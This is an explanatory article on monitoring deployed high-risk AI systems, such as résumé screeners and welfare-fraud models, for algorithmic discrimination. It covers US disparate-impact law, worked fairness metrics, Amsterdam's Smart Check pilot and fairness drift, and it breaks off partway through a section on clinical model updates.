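# Monitoring deployed high-risk AI systems for algorithmic discrimination, and the documentation it needs

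## What is algorithmic discrimination, and how is it measured?

Algorithmic discrimination is unlawful differential treatment or impact, based on a protected characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability, that results from using an AI system. Employers, banks, landlords, insurers and public agencies use such systems to help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, an insurance policy or a benefit. A system can pass its bias tests before release and still disadvantage a protected group (people who share one of those characteristics) when it is used on real applicants. Some lawmakers and researchers have therefore asked the organisations that use these systems to keep measuring the results. The right measure is not obvious, because the law defines discrimination in words rather than numbers, and several reasonable measures can give opposite answers.

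Suppose an employer buys a résumé-screening tool that either passes each application to a recruiter or rejects it. The company that built the tool is its developer ("provider" in European Union law), and the employer, which uses it to make decisions about people, is the deployer. In this invented example, the tool passed 50% of men and 44% of women in the developer's own test. On the employer's real applications, it passes 20% of men and 16% of women.

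A tool like this counts as high-risk, lawmakers' term for AI systems that play a part in decisions that seriously affect people. Each law defines the term separately. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205*, a 2024 Act that the state has since repealed, a system was high-risk if it made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in making one. Consequential decisions were those about education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome. The Act would therefore have covered the screening tool even if a recruiter made the final decision, because the recruiter never sees the résumés that the tool rejects.

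The same Act defined algorithmic discrimination as any situation in which using an AI system leads to "an unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors an individual or group" because of a protected characteristic. These characteristics included race and sex, but also limited proficiency in English, reproductive health and veteran status. The word "unlawful" ties the definition to existing discrimination law, so a gap between groups is not enough by itself. The Act also exempted developers and deployers who ran a system solely to test it for discrimination.

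### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

"Treatment or impact" refers to two legal theories. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. It would include setting the tool to subtract points from women's résumés, or from men's résumés to even out the result. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended it. For example, a tool that marks down gaps in employment will pass fewer women if the women in the applicant pool have more such gaps, even though the tool contains no rule about sex.

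An AI system can still discriminate by sex after the sex field is deleted from its data. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that other variables can encode the missing attribute indirectly. On a résumé, a first name or a women's college often indicates the applicant's sex.

The American law of disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about an employer that required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disadvantaged Black applicants and employees. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the employer under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It reasoned that Congress had aimed at the consequences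 of employment practices as well as the motives behind them.

A claim of this kind now has three steps, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel restates in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The complainant must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can answer by showing that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. The 20% and 16% selection rates in the résumé example bear only on the first step. No one can tell from selection rates whether the tool predicts good work, or whether another tool would predict it as well with a smaller gap.

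### Why a gap is evidence and not proof

A gap in pass rates can arise by chance, especially when the numbers are small, or from a real difference between the groups in something the job needs. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of the men but only 300 of the women hold a certain certificate. The tool passes 30% of certificate holders and 10% of everyone else, regardless of sex. It then passes 150 + 50 = 200 men and 90 + 70 = 160 women, which gives the 20% and 16% pass rates above.

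Whether that result is lawful depends on how the certificate relates to the job. The employer has a good defence if the job is electrical work and the certificate is a licence to do it. If the certificate is unrelated to the job, the tool has in effect recreated the diploma requirement in *Griggs*.

In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to identify the specific practice behind a disparity, so that employers would not be liable for "the myriad of innocent causes" that can unbalance a workforce. Congress overrode another part of the ruling in 1991 but kept this requirement. For sixty years, large American employers reported the race and sex of their workers to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII. According to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers'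 race* (2026), those figures were also usually not enough to prove discrimination, but they were often among the first things investigators looked at.

Equal pass rates do not rule out discrimination either. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the effects cancel and the pass rates match. Individuals in that group still face different decision rules from everyone else.

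How much weight a gap deserves is now a political dispute in the United States. In an opinion dated 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's rules were unconstitutional because they contemplated liability for disparate effects alone, whatever the employer's likely intent. The Office's main concern is that the threat of liability pushes employers to decide by race. Its leading example is New Haven's fire department, where white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam. The department had to either keep the results and risk a disparate-impact claim or discard them because of race. The Office reads the law as presuming that selection procedures are job-related and as reaching only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

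Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, takes a very different view. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* calls traditional civil rights law one of the few existing tools for holding automated hiring systems to account. It says an AI screener should be judged like any other screening device under the law, by whether it measures what the job requires. The two positions differ over how good the employer's justification has to be. Courts may adopt either position, and under both, a deployer that finds a gap still has to find out what caused it.

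### The measures and their formulas

To see what the common fairness measures capture, suppose the employer could learn which applicants were able to do the job. It usually cannot, because nobody sees how a rejected applicant would have performed. The counts below are again invented and keep the pass rates of 20% and 16%.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, passed | 150 | 120 |
| Qualified, rejected | 100 | 105 |
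| Unqualified, passed | 50 | 40 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 700 | 735 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

From these counts the employer can calculate each measure:

| Measure | Formula | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | passed ÷ all applicants | 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20% | 160 ÷ 1,000 = 16% |
| Impact ratio | group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate | 20 ÷ 20 = 1.00 | 16 ÷ 20 = 0.80 |
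| False positive rate | unqualified and passed ÷ all unqualified | 50 ÷ 750 = 6.7% | 40 ÷ 775 = 5.2% |
| False negative rate | qualified and rejected ÷ all qualified | 100 ÷ 250 = 40% | 105 ÷ 225 = 46.7% |
| Calibration, "pass" | qualified and passed ÷ all passed | 150 ÷ 200 = 75% | 120 ÷ 160 = 75% |
| Calibration, "reject" | qualified and rejected ÷ all rejected | 100 ÷ 800 = 12.5% | 105 ÷ 840 = 12.5% |

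Calculating the selection rate and the impact ratio requires only each applicant's group and the decision. Researchers call equal selection rates statistical parity, which corresponds to an impact ratio of 1.00. In the developer's test, the ratio for women was 44 ÷ 50 = 0.88, so the tool does worse by this measure in use than in testing. But the gap between men's and women's selection rates shrank from 6 percentage points in testing to 4 in use, so a deployer that tracked the difference instead of the ratio would have recorded an improvement.

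The best-known threshold for the impact ratio is the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, a selection rate below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for disparate impact. The tool is above the threshold with a ratio of 0.88 and exactly at it with a ratio of 0.80. If the tool had passed 159 women instead of 160, the 0.80 ratio would have been 0.795, which is below the threshold.

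One applicant in a thousand is a weak basis for distinguishing an acceptable tool from a suspect one. Ferrara objects to fixed thresholds for a similar reason, since they flag noise in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. The rule makes more sense as a rough way to pick out cases that deserve a closer look.

The EEOC has now decided to drop the four-fifths rule. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports that the commission has approved a final rule rescinding the Guidelines, and TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* puts the vote at 2–1 on 8 December 2026. Before the vote, the National Law Review quoted the EEOC's summary of the plan, which said that rescission would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the Guidelines. Liability for disparate impact under Title VII remains because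 it rests on the statute, so Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advised employers to keep monitoring for disparate impact. Employers can still calculate an impact ratio, and 0.80 is still a familiar reference point, but the EEOC, which enforces Title VII, no longer endorses it.

The two error rates compare how the tool treats women and men who are equally qualified or unqualified. It rejects 46.7% of qualified women and 40% of qualified men. Equalized odds, another standard from the research literature, requires both the false positive rate and the false negative rate to match across groups, so this tool fails it. The harmful error depends on what a "positive" means. In hiring, a positive is a favorable result, so a false negative hurts the applicant. In a system that predicts fraud or crime, a false positive hurts the person wrongly flagged.

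A system is calibrated across groups if the same share of people with a given score turn out to have the predicted quality in each group. The résumé tool gives only two scores, pass and reject. It is calibrated across men and women, because in both groups three-quarters of the applicants it passes are qualified, as are one in eight of those it rejects.

### COMPAS and the conflict between measures

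The same 2,000 decisions look borderline by the impact ratio, unfair to qualified women by the false negative rate, and completely fair by calibration. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recounts a similar dispute over COMPAS, a tool that the American criminal justice system has used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica investigated the tool and argued that its false positive rates differed by race, to the disadvantage of Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool satisfied a different standard, calibration across groups. Vadlamani and colleagues use an auditing tool called AVOIR as an illustration, and its results support both claims, each under its own definition of fairness.

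Both sides could be right because of base rates. A base rate is the share of a group that really has the outcome in question. Invented counts for a tool of this type show the effect:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk label, reoffended | 350 | 175 |
| High-risk label, did not reoffend | 150 | 75 |
| Low-risk label, reoffended | 150 | 225 |
| Low-risk label, did not reoffend | 350 | 525 |
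| All defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The base rate of reoffending was 50% in group A and 40% in group B. The tool was calibrated, because in both groups 70% of people labelled high-risk and 30% of people labelled low-risk reoffended. But among people who did not reoffend, the tool labelled 150 of 500 in group A as high-risk (30%) and 75 of 600 in group B (12.5%), so those in group A were more than twice as likely to get this damaging label.

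Better engineering would not generally remove the conflict, because the measures constrain one another arithmetically. Write *b* for a group's base rate and *v* for the share of positive predictions that turn out correct. Then

false positive rate = [*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − *v*) ÷ *v*] × (1 − false negative rate).

For group A this gives 1 × (0.3 ÷ 0.7) × 0.7 = 0.30, which matches the count. If two groups have the same *v*, as calibration requires here, but different base rates, the first factor differs, so at least one of the error rates must also differ. The exceptions are extreme cases, such as a tool that makes no false positive predictions.

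Improving one measure can also worsen another. Suppose the employer wants an impact ratio of 1.00 and decides to pass 40 more women. The tool sorts people only into pass and reject, so the employer has to pick the 40 at random from the rejected women, and about 5 of them will be qualified. Selection rates are now equal, but only 125 of the 200 women who pass are qualified (62.5%, against 75% of the men who pass). The false positive rate for women also rises from 5.2% to 9.7%, above the men's 6.7%. Picking those 40 because they are women would also expose the employer to a claim of disparate treatment.

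A monitor therefore has to say which measure it tracks and why. The impact ratio is the natural choice for the résumé employer because it corresponds most closely to the opening step of a disparate-impact claim, and the employer can calculate it every month without knowing who would have done the job well. But the ratio ignores qualifications, so when it falls, the employer should also check error rates if it has the data. A lender that sets interest rates by score has more reason to watch calibration, because it relies on a given score meaning the same risk for every borrower. The deployer should put its choice of measure in writing before looking at the results, so that it can't pick whichever defensible measure makes its system look best.

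## How does monitoring after release differ from testing before it?

Pre-release testing happens before a system handles real cases. Post-deployment monitoring repeatedly measures the system's outputs, and the decisions people base on them, while the system is in use. Both can use the impact ratio or any other measure the organisation has chosen. In the résumé example, the developer's documented test result of 0.88 is the baseline, and the employer's 0.80 is a monitoring result. The formula is the same, but the data, the people who hold them and the consequences of a bad result are different.

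| | Pre-release testing | Post-deployment monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Whose data | Past, benchmark or invented cases that the tester selects | The people who actually apply |
| What the measurement covers | Usually the system's output alone | The output and the final decision, including staff overrides |
| True outcomes | Often known, because the tester can select cases with a recorded outcome | Often late, and usually never known for rejected applicants |
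| Group membership | Known if the tester recorded or assigned it | Often missing, so the deployer has to ask or estimate |
| Who holds the information | The developer, who has the model, the training data and the test set | The deployer, who has the applications, the cut-off in use and the staff decisions |
| How often | Typically once per version | Continuously or at set intervals |
| What a failure leads to | Repair, or no release | Repair or withdrawal, after the system has already affected people |

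According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a developer's staff can inspect the model and its training data, outside auditors usually get partial access, and independent researchers and users can only try inputs and see the outputs. In the résumé example, the developer knows how the tool works but may never learn whom it rejected at this employer, while the employer has that information but can't look inside the tool.

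### What testing can do

A tester can change one thing at a time. For example, a tester can change the first name on a résumé from James to Emily and run both copies through the tool. Nothing else differs, so any change in the result comes from the name. Live data don't allow this comparison, because real men and women also differ in qualifications, experience and much else. A deployer can submit paired résumés to a tool already in use, but that is still testing rather than monitoring. A test that swaps only names also wouldn't detect a tool that marks down gaps in employment.

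Testers can also collect as many cases from a small group as they need, while an employer that monitors live applications has to wait until enough members of the group apply. If a tool passes 20% of applicants over 60 in the long run, but only 20 of an employer's 1,000 applicants are over 60, the rate among those 20 could easily be anywhere from 5% to 35%. With 1,000 résumés from people over 60, the range narrows to roughly 17.5% to 22.5%. Ferrara uses the term "resolution limit" of fairness for the smallest gap that can be detected in a group of a given size. The problem is worse for combinations of characteristics, such as being an older woman from one ethnic minority, because fewer applicants share them.

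The biggest advantage of testing before release is that a developer can reject a bad system before it harms anyone. The protection depends on the test, and the tester's choices can change the result substantially. In openresearch.amsterdam's *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning*, analysts working on another Amsterdam model mixed old and new cases before dividing them into training and test sets. Their average measure of bias, based on groups' false positive rates, fell from 0.40 to 0.16. A supplier can also tune a product to a known test. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel scandal, in which cars met emission limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road.

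### What only monitoring can see

No test set exactly reproduces the people who answer an employer's advertisements. The employer may also use a different setting from the one tested. In the example, the pass rate for men fell from 50% in the test to 20% at the employer, perhaps because the employer chose a stricter cut-off. A ratio of 0.88 at a lenient cut-off is weak evidence of what the ratio will be at a strict one.

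Staff behaviour can affect outcomes more than the tool does. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, the tool passes 200 men and 160 women, and recruiters then invite 100 of those men and 64 of those women to interview. Then 10% of men and 6.4% of women get an interview, an impact ratio of 0.64. An employer that logged only the tool's output would report 0.80. Recruiters could also narrow the gap by reconsidering rejected women, and that would not be recorded in the tool's log either. Vadlamani and colleagues treat how people trust and respond to AI outputs as a separate subject for auditing, and say it has no good benchmarks.

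Monitoring also shows how a system performs as conditions change. A test result describes only the conditions on the day of the test, and applicants, software versions and staff habits change afterwards. In 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American standards agency, held three workshops with practitioners on how to follow AI systems after release. It counts a wide range of work as monitoring, from tracking incidents to field studies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) presents the agency's findings on the gaps and open questions.

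Monitoring finds a problem only after it has affected people, and the problem is then harder to fix. Vadlamani and colleagues note that a deployer has to correct a live system quickly, which rules out retraining the whole model.

### Silent running, pilots and periodic audits

Silent running, also called shadow mode, combines features of testing before release and monitoring after it. The system processes real cases as they arrive, but nobody acts on its outputs. Hospitals often use this method. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a British evaluation, radiologists could not see the AI's outputs, which the evaluators reviewed afterwards. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends silent running because it captures the real mix of cases, which older training data may not, and includes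 checks for bias between subgroups at this stage.

An employer could do the same by having recruiters read every résumé for three months while the tool's verdicts go into a file they can't open. The employer would get the tool's pass rates for its own applicants before the tool had rejected anyone. It would also learn what recruiters thought of the people the tool would have rejected, which it can't learn once the tool is filtering them out. It would not learn how recruiters behave when they can see the verdict. *TRIAGE* likewise says that for medical AI, silent evaluation can detect changes in the data and in calibration, but only live evaluation can measure how the outputs change doctors' decisions. Practice is still uneven, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance on silent evaluation in healthcare.

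A pilot is live use that is limited in time, place or number of cases. Because staff see the outputs, it can reveal problems that silent running misses, but its errors also affect real applicants. A pilot is most informative if the old process continues for some comparable cases, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the new system is better or worse. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes a sequence for heart medicine: silent evaluation, early studies with clinicians, a randomised trial against ordinary prescribing, and finally surveillance for drift and inequity. Surveillance comes last because even a successful trial covers only a limited period.

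A periodic audit examines the records of a past period, often a year. It can go deeper than routine monitoring and can follow people through a whole process, as *Applied and Filtered* (2026) does with five years of decisions at a public employment agency. But the long interval between audits can delay the discovery of a problem, and the average for the period can hide it. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply each quarter, and the tool always passes 20% of the men. It passes 18% of the women for three quarters and 12% in the fourth. The ratio of women's to men's pass rates for the year is 16.5 ÷ 20 = 0.825, above the four-fifths mark, although the ratio in the last quarter was 0.60. More frequent checks would catch the fall sooner but would also increase the risk of a false alarm from chance variation.

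### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took a welfare-fraud model called Smart Check through several of these stages, and the pattern of bias reversed between them. The city both developed and deployed the model, so it had the information that a supplier and a customer would normally hold separately. It released versions of the model and agreed to run analyses for Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The main accounts are Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and Lighthouse Reports' technical report, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

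Caseworkers in Amsterdam review each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Smart Check, a model that city staff trained on 3,400 past investigations, was meant to take over the initial screening, reduce the number of investigations and increase the share that were justified. It calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and applications that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation. The designers left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

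The city chose to measure fairness by the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group, because it considered a needless investigation a burden that groups should carry equally. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants.

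The original model failed this test. According to Lighthouse Reports, it wrongly flagged 17.68% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.70% of Dutch ones. But flags on non-Dutch applicants were wrong less often (33.33%) than flags on Dutch applicants (39.60%). The two measures of fairness conflicted, as they did for COMPAS, and the city had to choose between them.

City staff responded by reweighting the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula for the weights: the share of cases that would fall in a category if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the share that actually does. In an invented set of 1,000 cases, half Western and half non-Western, investigators found problems with 200 Western and 300 non-Western applications. If nationality and outcome were unrelated,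 each number would be 250. Problem cases get a weight of 250 ÷ 200 = 1.25 if Western and 250 ÷ 300 = 0.83 if non-Western, and these weights are reversed for cases without problems. Amsterdam shifted its weights in these directions.

On the test data, the correction worked. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and the city went ahead with a live pilot in the spring and summer of 2023. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. The two accounts of the investigation give these patterns:

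| Stage | Who was wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the model | Dutch nationals; women |
| Original model, in testing | Non-Dutch nationals (30% more often); applicants with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as often); men (14% more often) |
| Reweighted model, in testing | Western and non-Western applicants almost equal; men still more often than women |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Dutch nationals; women (22% more often) |

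Nobody has established why the pattern reversed. The pilot result resembles the caseworkers' own pattern, and it depends partly on human judgement, because an application counts as wrongly flagged when an investigator decides there was nothing to pursue. The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. But human experts also judged the test cases, so subjective labels can't easily explain the change by themselves.

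It is clearer why the model flagged too many people. More than half of its training cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the real population. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the 0.56 cut-off was too low. Raising it could have reduced needless investigations, but might not have removed the new gaps between groups.

The correction may also have shifted errors to groups the city wasn't checking. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants grew after the reweighting. The city later said that in its bias analysis it had not considered whether applicants had children. Ionescu and colleagues found a similar shift in simulations of medical prediction. Reweighting brought two groups' false negative rates closer together, but when the group with more true cases was a minority, about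 three-quarters of the improvement came from missing more of the minority's cases. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so it didn't reveal the shift. These simulations don't explain what happened in Amsterdam, where a missed case spares someone an investigation, but they show why a smaller gap in a test needs further checking.

The strength of the evidence for a 22% gap between women and men depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women. If the model wrongly flagged 100 men and 122 women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 11% of the time. If it wrongly flagged 200 men and 244 women, chance alone would do so between 1% and 2% of the time. The gap is also uncertain because Lighthouse Reports worked from totals that the city calculated, and the city could not reproduce all of its earlier results exactly.

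According to the summary of the city's own evaluation on openresearch.amsterdam, Smart Check appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists found that the model flagged more applications than before and was no better at picking out the right ones. These accounts can't both be correct, and the design of the pilot makes it hard to tell which is right. Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the manual process, so the city had no manual reviews from the same months for comparison.

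Before the pilot, the city described Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, a public list of Dutch government algorithms, under the title *Researchworthiness*. It promised close monitoring during the pilot and described three human steps between a flag and a final decision. It also stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city marked the model "out of use", but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes that statement from before the pilot.

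The accounts disagree about accuracy but agree on why the project ended. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. Members of the team wanted more time, perhaps another 12 months. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council accepted his decision in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

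Amsterdam then went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

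## Why can a system that passed its tests later disadvantage a group?

The résumé tool's impact ratio was 0.88 in the developer's test and 0.80 at the employer. The ratio can fall like this even if the model is not faulty and has not changed. The employer may attract different applicants, set a stricter cut-off or use the tool for a new purpose, and its staff may override the tool more often for one group. The developer may also have updated the model, sometimes with data that the tool's past decisions helped create. These causes affect different measures, so a deployer that monitors only one measure can miss some of them.

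### A stricter cut-off

Suppose the tool scores every résumé and passes those above a cut-off. Men's and women's scores follow bell curves of the same width, but the women's average is 0.15 standard deviations lower. This difference is small enough that a randomly chosen woman would still outscore a randomly chosen man 46% of the time.

Measure scores in standard deviations from the men's average, and call the cut-off *c*. Write Φ(*c*) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *c*. Then

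share of men who pass = 1 − Φ(*c*)

share of women who pass = 1 − Φ(*c* + 0.15)

The extra 0.15 is there because the cut-off lies that much further above the women's average. The developer put the cut-off at the men's median, so *c* = 0. Half the men passed, and 1 − Φ(0.15) = 44% of the women, a ratio of 0.88. The employer has few interview slots and wants only the top 20% of men, which requires *c* = 0.84. The share of women who pass is then 1 − Φ(0.99), or about 16%, and the ratio is 0.80. The same formulas give the ratio at any other cut-off:

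| Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75.5% | 0.94 |
| 50% | 44.0% | 0.88 |
| 20% | 16.1% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 7.6% | 0.76 |
| 5% | 3.6% | 0.73 |

The ratio falls because a bell curve thins out faster the further it gets from its centre. If equal numbers of men and women apply, there are about 99 women for every 100 men at the men's median score, 87 at the employer's cut-off, and 73 at two standard deviations above the men's average. Raising the cut-off excludes the scores at which the numbers of men and women are closest, so men make up a larger share of those who pass.

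A test at one cut-off can show equal pass rates even when the rates differ at other cut-offs. If men and women had the same average score but the women's scores were 10% less spread out, the ratio of women's pass rate to men's would be 1.00 at the median and 0.87 at the cut-off that passes 20% of men. A developer can discover this before release by calculating the ratio at every cut-off a customer might choose.

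A shift in the scores themselves is harder to anticipate. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a change in the type of X-ray machine doubled the share of women whom the system would have recalled for further tests. This result is about the overall recall rate, not a gap between groups. But if everyone's scores shift by the same amount while the cut-off stays fixed, the effect on the impact ratio is the same as moving the cut-off.

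### Different applicants

As in the certificate example, a tool that treats men and women alike still passes a smaller share of women if a smaller share of them are qualified, and the qualified share can differ between the test and real use. Suppose a tool passes 60% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones, whatever their sex. In the developer's test, 40% of the men and 40% of the women are qualified, so the tool passes 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30% of each. The employer finds its male applicants through a trade association and most of its female applicants through a general job site, so 40% of the men but only 30% of the women are qualified. The tool then passes 30% of the men and 25% of the women, and the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's drops from 1.00 to 0.83.

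The tool's error rates haven't changed, so a deployer that tracked only those would see no change. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves in general that if a classifier's selection rates were equal in training, they can become unequal in use when the share of true cases changes, even if the classifier stays the same. In this example, the remedy is probably to change where the employer advertises, because the tool treats equally qualified men and women alike.

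The mix of people can also change suddenly. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, patients and their symptoms changed so much that a model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, produced 43% more alerts, and its users had to switch it off temporarily (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025, *Emerging algorithmic bias*).

### A changed relation between inputs and outcomes

A selection criterion can become less relevant to the job even if the applicants stay the same. Suppose a tool favours people who have used a particular accounting program, and 200 of 1,000 men and 160 of 1,000 women have done so. While the employer uses that program, it can argue that the criterion is related to the job. If it switches to different software, the tool still passes the same 200 men and 160 women, but the criterion no longer identifies the people who can do the work. This weakens the employer's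 legal justification, but the employer can't detect the change from its monthly ratio of women's to men's pass rates, which is still 0.80.

The same problem can affect lending in an economic downturn. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) simulated a recession and found that variables about employment became more important for predicting repayment. Racial gaps in favourable decisions varied modestly, between about 1 and 3 percentage points, over the years tested.

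Cook County, Illinois, is a real case with larger effects. The county estimates the value of every home to set property tax. It revalues a third of its territory each year and keeps each estimate fixed until the next revaluation, while prices move. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) measured whether the county valued cheap homes at a higher share of their sale price than expensive ones, using a slope that is zero if the shares are equal and negative if owners of cheap homes pay too much. In the southern suburbs the slope was −0.46 in 2017. The tax then became fairer while the 2017 estimates were still in force, with the slope moving to −0.38, because prices rose fastest in the cheapest neighbourhoods.

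The county had meanwhile replaced its old regressions and manual adjustments with a machine-learning model. In Chicago, which got the model in 2021, it removed about half of the unfairness by this measure. In the southern suburbs, which got it in 2023, it had no detectable effect on the slope. Part of the distortion there had already disappeared, and prices had just stalled in the neighbourhoods where they had been rising fastest, so the model's new estimates for those neighbourhoods were too high. An evaluator who looked at only one of these areas would have credited or blamed the model for the effects of changes in the housing market. Liu's main measure compares cheap and expensive homes. In Chicago, the result for neighbourhoods with more minority residents is in the same direction but less precise.

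### New uses and uneven overrides

Developers test a tool for the uses they expect. Suppose the developer tested the résumé tool on outside applicants for warehouse jobs, and the employer later runs its own staff's records through it to choose trainee managers. The tool marks down gaps in employment, and a year of maternity leave looks like a gap in personnel records. The developer's 0.88 does not measure the tool's effect in this use, and the developer may never hear of it. If a tool is built on a general-purpose language model, a manager can repurpose it this way just by typing a different instruction.

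Recruiters who reconsider applicants the system rejected can widen or narrow the gap between men and women. Suppose they reinstate 40 men and 8 women, mostly people recommended by current employees. Out of 1,000 applicants of each sex, the number who go forward rises from 200 to 240 men and from 160 to 168 women. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's falls from 0.80 to 0.70, even though each reinstatement may have been reasonable.

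Discrimination can move from one step of a process to another when the system changes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) cites a 2021 study of ride-hailing by Mejia and Parker, conducted after the platforms had changed what drivers could see about a passenger before accepting a request. Mejia and Parker no longer found the discrimination that earlier researchers had documented at that stage. They found it in drivers' cancellations after accepting, which an audit of acceptances alone would have missed.

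### Ten years of surgical predictions

Fairness drift is the term researchers use for a change over time in the gap between groups. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, a 2022 article, defined it as performance that drifts differently in different groups. Davis and colleagues then measured it over a decade, using records of 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They trained three models on the 2013 cases to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery.

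The researchers checked each model every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They compared Black with White patients and women with men on measures that included accuracy (the share of correct predictions) and calibration (how closely predicted risks match actual rates). They also ran a second version of each model, which they updated whenever its calibration for the whole population got worse. The gaps moved in several directions:

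| Model and gap | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, accuracy by race | Widened | Still widened, though accuracy improved for both groups |
| Readmission, accuracy by race | Stable | Stable |
| Readmission, accuracy by sex | Widened | Returned almost to its starting size |
| Death, accuracy by sex | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia, accuracy by sex | Widened | No detectable effect |
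| Pneumonia, calibration by sex | Narrowed | Stable |

The last row shows that the gap between groups can narrow because a model got worse. The pneumonia model's calibration worsened for men and stayed about the same for women. Updating the model helped men more than women, and the gap no longer narrowed. A hospital that judged the model by the gap alone would have preferred the version with the worse predictions.

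Updating helped overall performance more than fairness, perhaps partly because of the type of update. Davis and colleagues recalibrated the models instead of retraining them from scratch. Recalibration applies one correction to everybody's predicted risk, for example by lowering every prediction slightly. Men accounted for 91% of the operations, so a correction that suits the whole population will mostly suit men, and the researchers think this is a likely reason for the pneumonia result. Full retraining could have had different effects.

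The study is exploratory. The researchers tested many measures without adjusting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter significance threshold than usual. The sample was too small to follow patients who were neither Black nor White. Even so, the accuracy gap between women and men grew in all three original models, which suggests that this kind of drift is common enough to look for.

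### When the developer updates the model

*Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) examines an update that adds a kind of data available for only some patients. Using 78,475 emergency visits, the study compares a model updated with laboratory results against one retrained on the old inputs. Both models predict, three hours after arrival, which patients will be admitted to hospital, and each puts the 20% of visits with the highest predicted risk on an alert list.

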